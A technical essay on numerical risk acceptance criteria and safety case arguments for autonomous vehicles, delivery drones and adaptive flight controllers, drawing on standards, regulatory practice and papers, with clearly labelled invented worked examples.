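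Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, lets whoever writes the safety case define "safe". They also expect companies that care mainly about compliance to read any definition in the way that costs them least. A limit meant to bind a developer therefore needs a stated unit, a rule for what counts as exposure, and someone other than the developer to settle disputes.

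### Laws, contracts and company policies

A numerical limit set in law is the most likely to meet all three conditions, because it applies to every developer, a regulator cannot easily change it for one of them, and courts can settle what it means.

A customer's contract can set a limit that looks just as strict, but a limit set from outside the developer doesn't necessarily reflect the interests of the people at risk. A warehouse owner who buys robots may specify a maximum rate of dangerous failures, define the test and refuse delivery if the robots fail it. But the owner and the developer can amend the contract whenever both agree. If the robots fail in November and the owner needs them for Christmas, both may gain from relaxing the limit, while the workers beside the robots have no say.

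Medical device manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires them to do so but does not specify an acceptable level. Senior management must write a policy for choosing the criteria, based on the applicable regulations and standards and taking into account the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. The manufacturer then records the criteria in a risk management plan. The plan must include criteria for harms whose probability cannot be estimated, a requirement that matters for devices that learn.

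Under this standard, two makers of adaptive insulin pumps could tolerate different rates of dangerously low blood sugar, and both could comply. The plan gives some protection against late changes because the manufacturer must record them, but no other body chooses the limit. There is a reasonable case for letting manufacturers choose it. Devices range from thermometers to heart valves, and the patient who bears the risk usually receives the benefit, so a single limit would suit few of them. EU law also requires all manufacturers, even those with lenient policies, to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Still, a pump that meets only its maker's criterion does not meet an external one, though it comes closer if a regulator examines and approves the criterion before the clinical trial.

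Norway's petroleum rules, by contrast, let operators choose their own risk limits but specify what the limits must cover. *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, published by the offshore regulator Havtil, requires limits for the whole workforce, groups of workers at particular risk, loss of main safety functions, acute pollution and damage to third parties. Havtil does not let operators use a risk calculation to set aside specific safety rules, and it expects them to consider further reductions even when they meet their own limits. A later report for Havtil, *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, compared four ways of regulating these limits, including an improved version of the current one, and found advantages and disadvantages in all of them.

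### Koopman and Widen's criticism of net risk

A limit can satisfy every condition of externality and still measure too little. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that an overall improvement on human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. They are responding to the automated vehicle industry, which tends to argue that its vehicles should be allowed on the road if they reduce total deaths. Koopman and Widen criticize the comparison with human drivers, but most of their argument applies equally to a fixed limit on deaths per hour.

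Koopman and Widen's first premise is that nobody can measure a death rate early in a deployment. There is about one death per 74 million miles driven on American roads and one per 192 million on British roads, while robotaxi companies in early 2024 claimed one to three million miles each. A fleet as dangerous as American drivers would have a 96 per cent chance of covering 3 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 67 per cent chance. Less serious crashes provide data sooner, but Koopman and Widen doubt how well those crashes predict deaths, partly because one faulty software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes across a fleet.

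Fleets have driven much further since then, so the premise is weaker against an established operator, although each major update makes it unclear which earlier miles still count. The objection is also to the evidence rather than the limit, since a fleet may meet a limit on deaths even if nobody can yet show that it does.

Even with perfect data, a limit on total deaths would not account for who dies. Koopman and Widen imagine vehicles that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. Few people would call that acceptable, yet the vehicles could still meet such a limit. Harm can also be concentrated in less extreme ways. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, Koopman and Widen count 11 around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. That is a cause for concern but does not prove a transfer of risk, because the district also has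 unusually many emergency calls.

A total also doesn't show how people die. Suppose automated vehicles cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. A human driver who killed someone this way could not use a good overall record as a defence, because courts judge the facts of the particular case. Koopman and Widen want computer drivers held to the same standard. They accept that a rule against rolling stops would increase deaths if such stops prevented enough rear-end collisions, but they still reject the behaviour. Their reasons concern law and public trust as much as injury, so this part of their argument persuades only someone who thinks acceptable safety includes more than the amount of harm.

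The last premise concerns known defects. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, orders or prompts recalls over particular dangerous features, and has not usually asked whether the vehicle is safer overall. For example, it had Tesla recall vehicles that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) therefore requires an acceptably safe system to have no recallable behaviour, even if its net risk is satisfactory. ALARP supports the same conclusion without relying on American practice. If a developer knows of a defect that kills people and could fix it cheaply, the risk is higher than reasonably practicable, however low the total risk is.

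### Two fleets with the same death rate

The premise about victims is the easiest to test with numbers. The table compares human drivers with two automated fleets that could replace them, in a hypothetical region of six million people where taxis run for 600 million hours a year.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 45 | 36 | 12 |
| Pedestrians | 15 | 12 | 36 |
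| Total | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| Hours per death | 10 million | 12.5 million | 12.5 million |

Both fleets save 12 lives a year and satisfy the European figure. Fleet A makes travel safer for everybody, whereas fleet B protects its passengers but more than doubles pedestrian deaths. A limit on individual risk would not distinguish between them either. If fleet B's 36 pedestrian deaths are spread evenly over the population, each resident's yearly risk is about 1 in 167,000, below both HSE's limit for the public and the railway criterion.

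How unfair fleet B is depends on who walks. If riding and walking were spread evenly across the population, each person would gain more safety as a passenger than they lost as a pedestrian. In most places, children, older people and those who cannot afford taxis walk more and ride less, so they would face added risk so that others could be safer.

Fleet B might break EU law, depending on what caused the shift. The European Commission forbids manufacturers to put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside it. Software that swerved towards the pavement to spare its passengers would break this rule. If the cause were poor detection of pedestrians at night, the rule would probably not apply, because the manufacturer would not have prioritised the passengers.

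### Adding further limits

Supporters of explicit criteria can reply by adding more of them. A cap of 15 pedestrian deaths would accept fleet A and reject fleet B. Another criterion could limit how often vehicles run red lights, and a third could require the developer to fix known defects. Koopman and Widen similarly define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, including a limit on net risk. Their criticism therefore applies to relying on a single criterion, not to explicit criteria in general.

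The reply does not settle which groups should have their own limit. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, cyclists, children, older people, people with disabilities, people with darker skin and wearers of distinctive ethnic clothing, among others. Dividing the deaths among more groups leaves fewer to count in each, which makes an already difficult measurement harder. Testing more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator ran 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a fair fleet, that fleet would have a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

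It also doesn't settle what to do when limits conflict with saving lives. A third fleet that killed 20 occupants and 16 pedestrians a year would exceed the pedestrian cap by one death but kill 12 fewer people than fleet A. Koopman and Widen accept that preventing transfers of risk may reduce the technology's benefits. Aven and Vinnem (2004) would use cost-effectiveness, in a wide sense, to guide decisions instead of preset limits. That approach could admit the third fleet, but pedestrians' protection would then depend on how much weight decision-makers gave to fairness in each case. A sensible compromise might be for the regulator to make a public decision when a fleet breaches a group limit by a small amount, and to refuse the fleet when the breach is large.

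People can only set limits on behaviour they have thought of. Robotaxis have driven into wet concrete, dragged emergency tape down the street and blocked fire crews by stopping in places their software had classed as safest. Before these incidents, probably no one would have proposed a numerical limit on how long a robotaxi may delay a fire engine. Such omissions are more likely when a system learns new behaviour in service.

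### Tolerable risk in complex systems

Burton and McDermid argue that one measure, such as accidents over time, is no longer enough for complex systems, because developers cannot show with confidence that they meet it, conditions vary too much to extrapolate from tests, and the system and its surroundings keep changing. They instead define tolerable residual risk through a set of indicators. The developer sets these at deployment, possibly based on the record of similar or less automated systems, and gives each a target, a tolerance and a required level of statistical confidence. Some criteria would apply only to particular scenarios, and the industry would standardise them. Operators would then monitor the indicators and report a selection to the regulator.

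This is one of three conditions Burton and McDermid place on deployment. Another is that developers and regulators understand how hard the task is to specify and assure. Reading speed signs, for example, is easier to specify and assure than recognising pedestrians in a city. The third concerns standards. If suitable ones exist, a regulator can apply them, restricting what the system does or where it operates if necessary. If none exist, the developer can argue that other measures achieve an equivalent level of risk, and the regulator can prohibit the system if the developer cannot make that argument. Burton and McDermid also rule out safety-related work in open surroundings for systems that change their own goals, which is stricter than most proposals for adaptive systems.

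Burton and McDermid discuss with approval a British proposal in which one regulator first approves the safety case and a second later compares the accident rate with a target. This avoids having to estimate the residual risk before deployment, but the public bears that risk while the data accumulate. If the fleet of 1,500 taxis were three times as dangerous as the European figure allows, it would kill 1.8 people a year on average, yet there would be a 46 per cent chance that the regulator would see no more than one death in the first year. The other indicators would have to reveal the problem, and Burton and McDermid concede that more research is needed to find ones that give early warning.

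International rules are moving in a similar direction. In June 2026 a United Nations body adopted common rules for automated driving that require audited safety management over the system's whole life (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group's Japanese co-chair had explained in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley describes the safety case as the centre of the draft and says the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is below an "unreasonable risk" threshold. An approval authority without its own figure for that threshold would be in much the same position as the city that copied the robot maker's number into its permit.

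## The argument from a risk criterion to acceptable safety

Even an authority with its own figure needs grounds for believing that a particular system meets it. In an explicit-criterion argument, the developer claims that a system is acceptably safe because its estimated risk is within an external limit. For an adaptive system, this claim rests on six premises:

1. The criterion applies to this system and this use.
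2. The developers have identified the hazards completely enough.
3. They have estimated the risk from each hazard soundly.
4. The sum of these risks is within the limit.
5. All of this holds in every state that adaptation can reach.
6. No further reduction of the risk is reasonably practicable.

Makers of conventional systems can skip the premise about adaptation. The premise about further risk reduction matters only where the law requires more than meeting the risk limit, as the British ALARP duty does.

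Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a premise a defeater. A defeater leaves the conclusion without support until the developer answers it, but it doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. The developer may answer it with more evidence or by narrowing the claim, for example to cover only flights over farmland. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for the safety arguments of automated vehicles that separates the argument about risk from an argument about confidence, which gives reasons to trust each step. Many defeaters weaken only the confidence argument.

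### An invented drone

The following example is invented, including all its figures. A delivery drone flies over fields and small towns, and its controller relearns how to fly if something damages a wing. The regulator's limit is one fatal accident on the ground per million flight hours. One loss of control in 20 kills somebody on the ground, so the limit allows 20 losses of control per million hours. The developers divide these into four risk budgets:

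| Cause of the loss of control | Losses allowed per million hours | Resulting fatal accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged flight | 5 | 0.25 |
| False activation of adaptation | 2 | 0.10 |
| Wing damage | 5 | 0.25 |
| Other causes | 8 | 0.40 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 |

Damage occurs 100 times per million hours. If at most 5 losses are allowed in that time, the controller may lose control in at most 5 per cent of these cases. This turns the hourly limit into a requirement on the controller each time it has to relearn, much like the ejection seat's failure rate per use.

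False activation means that the controller wrongly infers damage and retunes itself while the wing is intact. Suppose one false activation in 50 ends in a loss of control. The budget of 2 losses then allows 100 false activations per million hours. If the controller checks for damage once a second, it makes 3.6 billion checks in that time, so at most one check in 36 million may give a false alarm. Even at that rate, about half of all alarms would be false, because real damage is just as rare as the false alarms.

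### What can defeat the premises

A criterion can fail to apply because it covers the wrong harm. The drone's limit concerns people on the ground, so it does not cover the crew of a helicopter that the drone might hit. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025), a preview of a talk on acceptable risk, states more generally that numerical criteria need a context and cover only some of a system's safety-relevant properties. The talk proposed a criterion of effectively no incidents in a whole fleet. For a large operator, this would presumably be much stricter than an hourly rate, since 1,000 drones each flying 2,000 hours a year could cause two fatal accidents a year and still meet the drone's limit.

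An operator can also change how the drone is used while the system stays the same. Over a dense city, where perhaps one loss of control in five would kill someone, the drone would cause four fatal accidents per million hours instead of one. On a coast where birds damage wings twice as often, losses of control after wing damage would rise from 5 to 10 per million hours, and the total would rise to 25. The operator could make either change without telling the people who wrote the safety case.

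The list of hazards may be incomplete, and adaptation creates hazards that are easy to overlook. Suppose a mechanic replaces a broken wing, but the controller keeps the rules it learnt for flying without that wing. The drone then takes off with the wrong rules. If mechanics make 100 such repairs per million hours and one repaired drone in ten loses control on its next flight, this hazard adds 10 losses per million hours. That is half the limit, and the budget includes none of these losses. A fault tree of the original design would probably miss this hazard, because every component works as its designers intended.

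Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but developers can show that competent people searched with suitable methods, ran simulations to look for surprises and kept adding to the list after incidents. Alexander and colleagues want safety arguments for adaptive systems to rest mainly on the properties of the product, but they accept that confidence in the search for hazards has to come from evidence about the process. Developers can also reserve part of the risk limit for hazards they have missed. There is no good way to calculate the size of this reserve, but allocating the whole limit to known causes assumes that unknown ones add no risk.

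Estimates for learning software often go wrong in the step from a performance score to a risk. A damage detector that checks once per second and is right 99.9 per cent of the time would make 3.6 million errors per million hours. If most of these were false alarms, they would exceed the drone's allowance of 100 by a factor of many thousands. The score also doesn't distinguish a missed crack that hardly affects the flight from one that brings the drone down.

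Another common error is to multiply two figures that belong to different conditions. Suppose the controller loses 5 per cent of damaged drones in calm-air tests. In service, 20 of the 100 cases of damage happen in storms, where it loses 30 per cent. The test result and the count of 100 are both correct, but multiplying them gives 5 expected losses, which just meets the budget. The correct figure is 80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.30 = 10, twice the budget.

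Some safety cases set a limit for each hazard but make no claim about the total risk. Examples are the small case that Holloway writes out and the one in Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns*, which gives yearly limits for individual hazards. This approach works if whoever set the individual limits allowed for the number of hazards, as the aviation regulators did when they divided the overall limit by a hundred. Otherwise, a drone with 40 hazards, each causing 0.05 fatal accidents per million hours, could pass all 40 checks and still cause twice the total that the regulator permits.

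Uncertainty accumulates too. If the developers are 95 per cent confident that the drone meets each of its four budgets, their confidence that it meets all four could be as low as 80 per cent. Estimating the total directly may give them higher confidence, since a good result in one budget can offset a poor one in another.

The premise about adaptation is the hardest to support, because the other estimates describe the controller at one moment. Hauge and Stølen propose a format for arguing it, in which the developers state the purpose of adaptation, the conditions required before the system adapts (the precondition), the means of ensuring a safe change (the transition) and the conditions that hold afterwards and guarantee safety (the postcondition). The developers also explain why the resulting variation in behaviour does no harm.

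This argument is close to a proof by induction. If the drone starts in a safe state, and every adaptation from a safe state leads to another safe state, then the drone stays safe however often it adapts. The postcondition of each adaptation must therefore guarantee the precondition of the next. The argument fails for the repaired wing because the mechanic changes the aircraft between two adaptations, and the rules that were safe before the repair are unsafe after it.

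A small doubt about whether each adaptation preserves safety also accumulates over many adaptations. If each adaptation has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving a safe system safe, independently of the others, the chance that the system is still safe after 1,000 adaptations is only about 37 per cent. A controller that discards what it has learnt after each flight avoids most of this accumulation, but it must learn again on the next flight.

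Some of the reasoning may have to happen during operation. Diemert and Weber suggest that the analysis results a self-adaptive system stores while running can sometimes count as an implicit safety case for a particular adaptation, though they note that the term is contradictory because a safety case requires a documented argument. Before release, an authority could still review the drone's rule for accepting adaptations, though not each decision. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) provides reusable templates, including patterns for models that change and for risk decisions based on thresholds, and an explicit-criterion argument for a learning system needs both.

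The premise about further reduction can fail even if the developers have examined every hazard. Developers often argue that a system's risk is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is, but some measures reduce the risk from several hazards at once. Suppose parachutes for the whole fleet cost £400,000 and halve the chance that a loss of control kills. If the fleet flies a million hours, exactly meets its limit and kills one person in each fatal accident, the parachutes prevent half a death, worth £500,000 at HSE's 2001 value. The four causes account for £125,000, £50,000, £125,000 and £200,000 of that benefit. Developers who analysed each cause separately would reject the parachutes every time, because they cost more than any one of these amounts, even though their total benefit exceeds their cost.

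### Where the limit enters the York argument

Alexander and colleagues outlined two ways of arguing that an adaptive flight controller's risk is acceptable. One compares it with a conventional controller. The other, which they label RC2, argues that the risk is ALARP and has four goals:

| Goal | What the developers have to show | What this means for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The adaptive system behaves safely in conditions where a conventional one would not | It keeps flying after damage that would bring down an ordinary drone |
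| G2 | Only adaptive techniques can provide this benefit | A stronger wing or a preset programme for each kind of damage would not do as well |
| G3 | Reducing the risks of adaptation further would cost more than it gains | Better sensors or more training would not be worth the money |
| G4 | The risks have come down to a tolerable level | It loses control at most 20 times per million hours |

G4 applies an external limit, and the other three goals can all hold even when a system exceeds it. Suppose a conventional drone loses control in 60 per cent of damage cases. With no false activations and the same budgets for everything else, it has 5 + 60 + 8 = 73 losses per million hours. An adaptive drone that loses control in 10 per cent of cases has 5 + 2 + 10 + 8 = 25. This is a benefit, and the developers may be right that only adaptation could provide it and that any further improvement would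 cost too much. But the adaptive drone still exceeds the limit of 20, so G4 fails and the regulator should refuse it.

If the conventional drone is already in service, refusing the safer one leads to more deaths, which is the main reason comparative arguments are attractive. The case for refusing anyway is that the conventional drone exceeds the limit by even more, and its use is a poor reason to accept another drone that also exceeds it.

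Alexander and colleagues call G4 "needed for a full ALARP argument" but do not say who decides what is tolerable. A developer who chose the tolerable level of risk could complete RC2 without any external criterion.

The strictness of RC2 also depends on G3, which Alexander and colleagues word as a plain comparison of costs and benefits. This wording assumes that the risk is not in the region where British law requires a gross disproportion between the two. They made this assumption for simplicity and note that relaxing it would change a parameter of the argument but not its structure. A developer in Britain would usually have to relax it.

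The other detail concerns new risks that adaptation creates. Alexander and colleagues state as a principle that adaptation should bring a benefit "without any increase in risk", and they assume that efforts to save a damaged aircraft cannot make an undamaged one more dangerous. They consider making this assumption a goal and say it also underlies G3. Read strictly, the assumption rules out the invented drone, because its budget allows two losses per million hours from false activation, a cause of loss that a conventional drone doesn't have.

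Elsewhere they are less strict. Their goal for detecting damage is to prevent false activation or reduce it to an acceptable likelihood, and a risk budget can be used to set that likelihood. Allowing some false activations seems reasonable when the people exposed to them are the same people who benefit from fewer crashes after damage. It is harder to defend when they are different people, as they would be if the drones trained over one town and delivered to another.

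The 2007 report left the full argument patterns to a second phase, and Alexander, Kelly and McDermid followed it in 2008 with a report on safety case patterns. Hauge and Stølen cite the later report and name two patterns of their own, Acceptable Risk and Constrained Adaptive Control, for a design in which a conventional controller can take over from an adaptive one. They consider either pattern sufficient to demonstrate safety. Constrained control is sufficient only if the constraints were derived from a risk limit, because keeping a controller within bounds shows little about its risk until someone shows how often a drone within those bounds still crashes.

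### Tolerability and ALARP as separate claims

Developers can also apply the limit earlier, when they write the safety requirements. They then have to argue that the requirements are valid, meaning that the risk of a system that met them would be tolerable and ALARP. This differs from G4, which concerns the risk that the finished drone has achieved. One requirement is that the drone lose control in no more than 5 per cent of damage cases. It is valid only if damage occurs at most 100 times per million hours and at most one loss of control in 20 is fatal. A drone could meet this requirement and still be too dangerous if the count of 100 came from a region with fewer birds than the one where it flies.

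Arguing validity early lets the developers find out before they have spent their budget whether the requirement is beyond what current machine learning can do. If it is, they can restrict the drone to safer routes. However, the training data act as the detailed requirements for a learning component. A requirement about "damage" will in effect mean the kinds of damage that the developers simulated, so the claim of validity has to cover the simulations too.

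Tolerability and ALARP need different evidence, so it helps to argue them separately. Suppose the developers train the controller on simulated damage, and each week of training lowers its rate of losses. They may reach a point where another week would be expensive and gain almost nothing, while the controller still loses 8 per cent of damaged drones. The risk is then ALARP, at least with that method, but it exceeds the limit. Or the controller may lose 5 per cent after two weeks, when a cheap third week would bring losses down to 2 per cent. The risk is then within the limit but not ALARP. If the developers claim only that the risk is "acceptable", they can easily use their effort to excuse exceeding the limit in the first case, or use the limit to excuse skipping the third week in the second.

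Records of design and training bear mainly on ALARP, because they show which improvements the developers tried and when the gains levelled off. The 5 per cent estimate has to come from damage cases that the developers have not used for training or tuning, because a controller tuned on the test cases would do better on them than on new ones. Experience in service can bear on both claims, since it may reveal a cheap improvement and may show that real damage differs from the simulations.

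The ALARP claim is the weaker of the two for machine learning. Engineers have little evidence of how much each training measure reduces risk, so they cannot easily tell which measures are worth their cost. Gains can also level off and then resume when somebody finds a better method. Stopping when progress slows is sensible for a project with a finite budget, but that decision needs revisiting whenever the state of the art improves.

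### Dividing the limit between hazards

The drone's budgets of 5, 2, 5 and 8 are arbitrary, and real developers would need a reason for theirs. Equal shares are the simplest choice, but they are too strict for hazards that are hard to control and too lenient for those that are easy. Developers could choose the budgets that make the total limit cheapest to meet. They could also move spare allowance between budgets later. If undamaged flight turned out to cause one loss per million hours instead of five, the budget for damage could rise from 5 to 9, and the controller would be allowed to lose 9 per cent of damaged drones. The total would stay at 20, though the developers might still not be allowed to use the spare allowance under ALARP.

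The Swedish research project ESPLANADE (2020) proposed a "risk norm" for a similar problem in automated driving. *The quantitative risk norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible consequences of incidents into classes and sets a maximum frequency for each class. It then defines types of incident, assigns them to the classes, and uses the permitted frequency of each type as a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the design.

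The table below applies the idea to an automated car, with invented figures. The limits are 1 death and 10 serious injuries per 10 million hours.

| Type of incident | Permitted per 10 million hours | Share that kill | Deaths | Share that seriously injure | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian above 30 km/h | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h or less | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 15% | 3.0 |
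| Hitting another vehicle | 80 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 5% | 4.0 |
| Total | 102 | | 1.0 | | 8.2 |

The safety goals are the figures in the second column. The limit on deaths constrains this car, because the car is still 1.8 below the limit on serious injuries. A designer can work towards "at most 20 slow collisions with pedestrians" more easily than towards a total of deaths, and slow collisions are frequent enough to give some early warning.

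Warg and colleagues count completeness among the main benefits of their approach. A list of faults inside a car may always lack one, but every collision with a pedestrian is either above 30 km/h or not. The same categories apply after the software changes, which makes the approach attractive for systems that learn. However, it makes only the goals complete. The developers still have to find out what could cause each type of incident, and if they miss a cause, their estimate will be too low. The invented table also leaves out cars that hit trees or block ambulances, so someone has to check that the types cover every harm within the criterion.

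The maker can shift risk from one group to another by changing how it divides the limit. If it halved the permitted collisions with other vehicles to 40, that would remove 0.2 deaths from the total, and it could then permit three fast collisions with pedestrians instead of two. Total deaths would stay at 1.0, so only a separate cap on pedestrian deaths, like the one that distinguished fleet A from fleet B, would prevent this shift.

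Risk limits can also guide a vehicle while it drives. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, use limits on the rates of accidents, injuries and deaths to adjust the constraints on the path a car may plan. They simulated a jaywalking pedestrian and a vehicle following close behind, so that braking hard for the pedestrian could cause a rear-end collision. They found safety benefits in considering several levels of injury. A criterion that counted only collisions would give a collision that dents a bumper the same weight as one that kills a pedestrian.

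However, a car that adjusts its driving to a risk limit could go faster if its risk has been well below that limit. The fleet would still meet the criterion, but its risk would rise towards the maximum. Developers who want to claim that risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) would have to prevent this, for example by making the car use the limit only to become more cautious.

### Limits for a whole fleet and for single scenarios

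Loba and colleagues distinguish two kinds of acceptance criteria. A global criterion applies to the system's overall performance across the situations it encounters, and developers check it with statistics from operation. A scenario-based criterion applies to the risk in a particular kind of situation. For both kinds, developers have to define the criterion in line with what those affected expect, then show that the system meets it and continues to meet it in service.

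For known hazardous scenarios, Loba and colleagues would have developers estimate the risk, set a tolerable level and add safety measures until the risk is low enough. For unknown scenarios, they ask for sufficient confidence that the remaining risk will not violate any of the criteria. Their top-level claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which they prefer to claiming safety because "safe" may lead people to expect no risk at all.

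The two kinds of criteria can lead to different decisions. If 20 of the drone's 100 cases of damage occurred in storms, and it lost control in 1 per cent of the calm cases and 21 per cent of the stormy ones, it would have 0.8 + 4.2 = 5 losses and exactly meet its budget. It would fail a criterion that allowed at most 10 per cent in any weather. That criterion protects people who live where storms are common, whose higher risk is not reflected in the average for the whole fleet.

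Meeting every scenario criterion doesn't guarantee the global one either. The total number of losses is the sum, over all scenarios, of how often each occurs multiplied by the chance of losing control when it does:

total losses = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + losses in unknown scenarios

Suppose the limits are 4 per cent in calm air and 9 per cent in storms, and the drone just meets both. With 80 calm cases and 20 stormy ones, there are 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 losses, which is within budget. If the operator moves to a region where half the damage happens in storms, losses rise to 2 + 4.5 = 6.5 per 100 cases. The drone still meets both limits but exceeds the overall budget.

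Before release, developers have to rely mostly on scenarios, because the statistics for a global criterion come from operation. They can use the formula to derive limits for individual scenarios from a global limit, then compare the predicted total risk with the actual total after release. A large difference would suggest that they had misjudged how often some scenario occurs or had missed one.

Loba and colleagues leave the connection between global and scenario-based criteria to future work, along with how to budget risk. They expect the budget to depend on more than physical harm. A slower car injures fewer people but delays everyone, so the tolerable risk of injury depends partly on how much mobility society will give up. Adaptation further complicates the connection between the criteria. As a controller learns, its chance of losing control in each scenario changes, and weather, routes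 and birds change how often the scenarios occur.

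## Keeping the argument valid while the system adapts

Developers have four ways to keep a risk claim valid while the controller continues to learn. They can limit what the system may learn, tailor the safety case to each kind of adaptation, recalculate the risk during operation, or agree with a regulator beforehand on which changes are acceptable.

### Safe bounds

The simplest way to protect a risk claim is to make it independent of what the system learns. Suppose a controller's behaviour depends on a set of learnt numbers, θ, and its design allows only values in a range Θ. If r(θ) is the rate of dangerous failures with those numbers, the developers have to show that

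r(θ) ≤ limit, for every θ in Θ

The risk claim then holds however much the system learns, because a weighted average of rates that are all within the limit is also within it. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, suggests a proof of this kind for controllers that adapt throughout a flight, so that "learning is about performance not safety".

Training can sometimes produce such a bound as a by-product. Alexander and colleagues describe a proposal for an aircraft fuel gauge that uses a neural network to estimate the quantity of fuel. The developers would control the training statistically to put an upper limit on the gauge's error. They could then base the safety case on the worst permitted error and ignore how the network reaches its readings. Alexander and colleagues thought a similar process might work for flight control but did not demonstrate it.

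Two arguments, B1 and B2, rely on safe bounds. In B1, the adaptive controller stays within the bounds by design. In B2, a separate monitor watches the aircraft and changes the controller's commands when necessary. B2 requires developers to show that the monitor can detect when the aircraft's motion departs from the intended motion and can correct the commands well enough to keep the aircraft safe. Neither argument covers damage so severe that no controller could cope with it.

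A badly chosen bound can cancel the benefit of adaptation. Some airliners limit how fast an actuator (the device that moves a control surface) works, or how long it runs at full speed. Suppose an intact aircraft never needs more than 10 degrees of difference between its left and right ailerons, and a limiter allows 12. If the aircraft loses a wingtip and needs 18 degrees to fly level, the limiter will hold the difference at 12, and the aircraft will roll over and crash even though every actuator stayed within its bounds.

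Alexander and colleagues therefore assume that the bounds must apply to the motion of the whole aircraft, such as how close it is to a stall. Alternatively, each actuator could keep its own limit and an aircraft-level limiter could override it, although they expect this hierarchy to be hard to design. Either way, the equipment needs enough information about the aircraft's path to determine when to intervene. The researchers consider themselves unqualified to judge how far this is possible and ask NASA for guidance.

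### The York goals for adaptation in operation

Bounds are one part of a broader argument, which Alexander and colleagues label OL1. Its claim is that adaptation in operation keeps the aircraft safe and makes the "abnormal but safe" region as large as possible. It has four goals:

| Goal | What the developers have to show | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The adaptive controller flies the aircraft properly | Side-by-side checks against conventional control laws, or tests of its handling in its own right |
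| G2 | Adaptation does not make flight less safe in the regions that were already safe | Reliable detection of the boundaries between regions |
| G3 | The aircraft can survive as much damage and as many failures as possible | Simulations of credible and challenging damage |
| G4 | The software matches its specification, and later changes cannot corrupt the normal control functions | Strict separation of the adaptive and conventional parts |

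G3 is closer to the ALARP duty than to a risk limit, because a controller can meet a risk limit and still fail G3 if a better design would save more damaged aircraft.

G4 is easiest to support if a conventional controller flies the aircraft and only the monitor adapts. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a simple monitor guards a complicated controller. The adaptive monitor would need the authority to overrule the controller, which could make certification harder. If it does, Alexander and colleagues think B1 may be preferable.

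### Deciding when to adapt

G2 depends on when the adaptive rules take control. Rushby expects a lower hurdle for a controller that adapts only when the aircraft is otherwise doomed, because there is little left to lose. The difficulty is then to make sure that this mode never starts at the wrong time. His upper bound on the risk, slightly simplified, is

risk ≤ f × c₁ × M + (1 − f) × c₂ × P

where f is the share of flights that need adaptation, c₁ is the cost of failing to adapt, M is the chance of failing to adapt when necessary, c₂ is the cost of adapting needlessly, and P is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that can trigger adaptation needlessly.

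Suppose that one flight in 100,000 needs adaptation, that failing to adapt always destroys the aircraft, and that needless adaptation destroys it one time in 50. To keep each term of the sum at or below one loss in a billion flights, M, the probability of failing to adapt when needed, can be as high as 1 in 10,000, but P, the probability of adapting needlessly, must be at most 1 in 20 million. The limit on P is stricter because almost every flight is an opportunity for needless adaptation, even though needless adaptation is far less likely to destroy the aircraft than a failure to adapt.

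Sensors generally cannot detect damage directly, so the system has to infer it from the way the aircraft flies. Alexander and colleagues consider letting the adaptive controller respond to the aircraft's handling at all times, without this inference. This avoids switching at the wrong moment, but it also gives the adaptive rules authority over undamaged flight, so the developers can no longer argue that the aircraft would have been lost anyway.

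American Airlines Flight 903 shows how a plausible rule for detecting faults can go wrong. On 12 May 1997, software on the Airbus A300 registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, treated the figure as implausible and reset the flight displays. The figure was correct, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from a major upset. The rule would have been reasonable in normal flight, but an adaptive controller for damaged aircraft has to work in the conditions that such rules classify as impossible.

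### Whether a monitor only moves the burden of proof

Developers who rely on a monitor to keep a learning controller safe have to show that the monitor works. The main advantage is that the monitor may be much easier to assess than the controller. For example, a circuit that cuts a heater's power at 90 °C follows one fixed rule, while the controller may change every day.

Developers may also be able to combine modest evidence about each part. Rushby reports from work with Bev Littlewood that, under certain conditions, engineers can multiply one part's failure rate by the probability that the other part is imperfect. If a controller fails dangerously on 1 flight in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its monitor has any relevant flaw, the combined risk is about 1 in a million flights. The developers still have to estimate both numbers, and one mistaken belief about the aircraft could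 make both estimates too low. Rushby thinks the most likely flaw is in the safety case itself, in which case the monitor would check the wrong thing even if it worked as designed.

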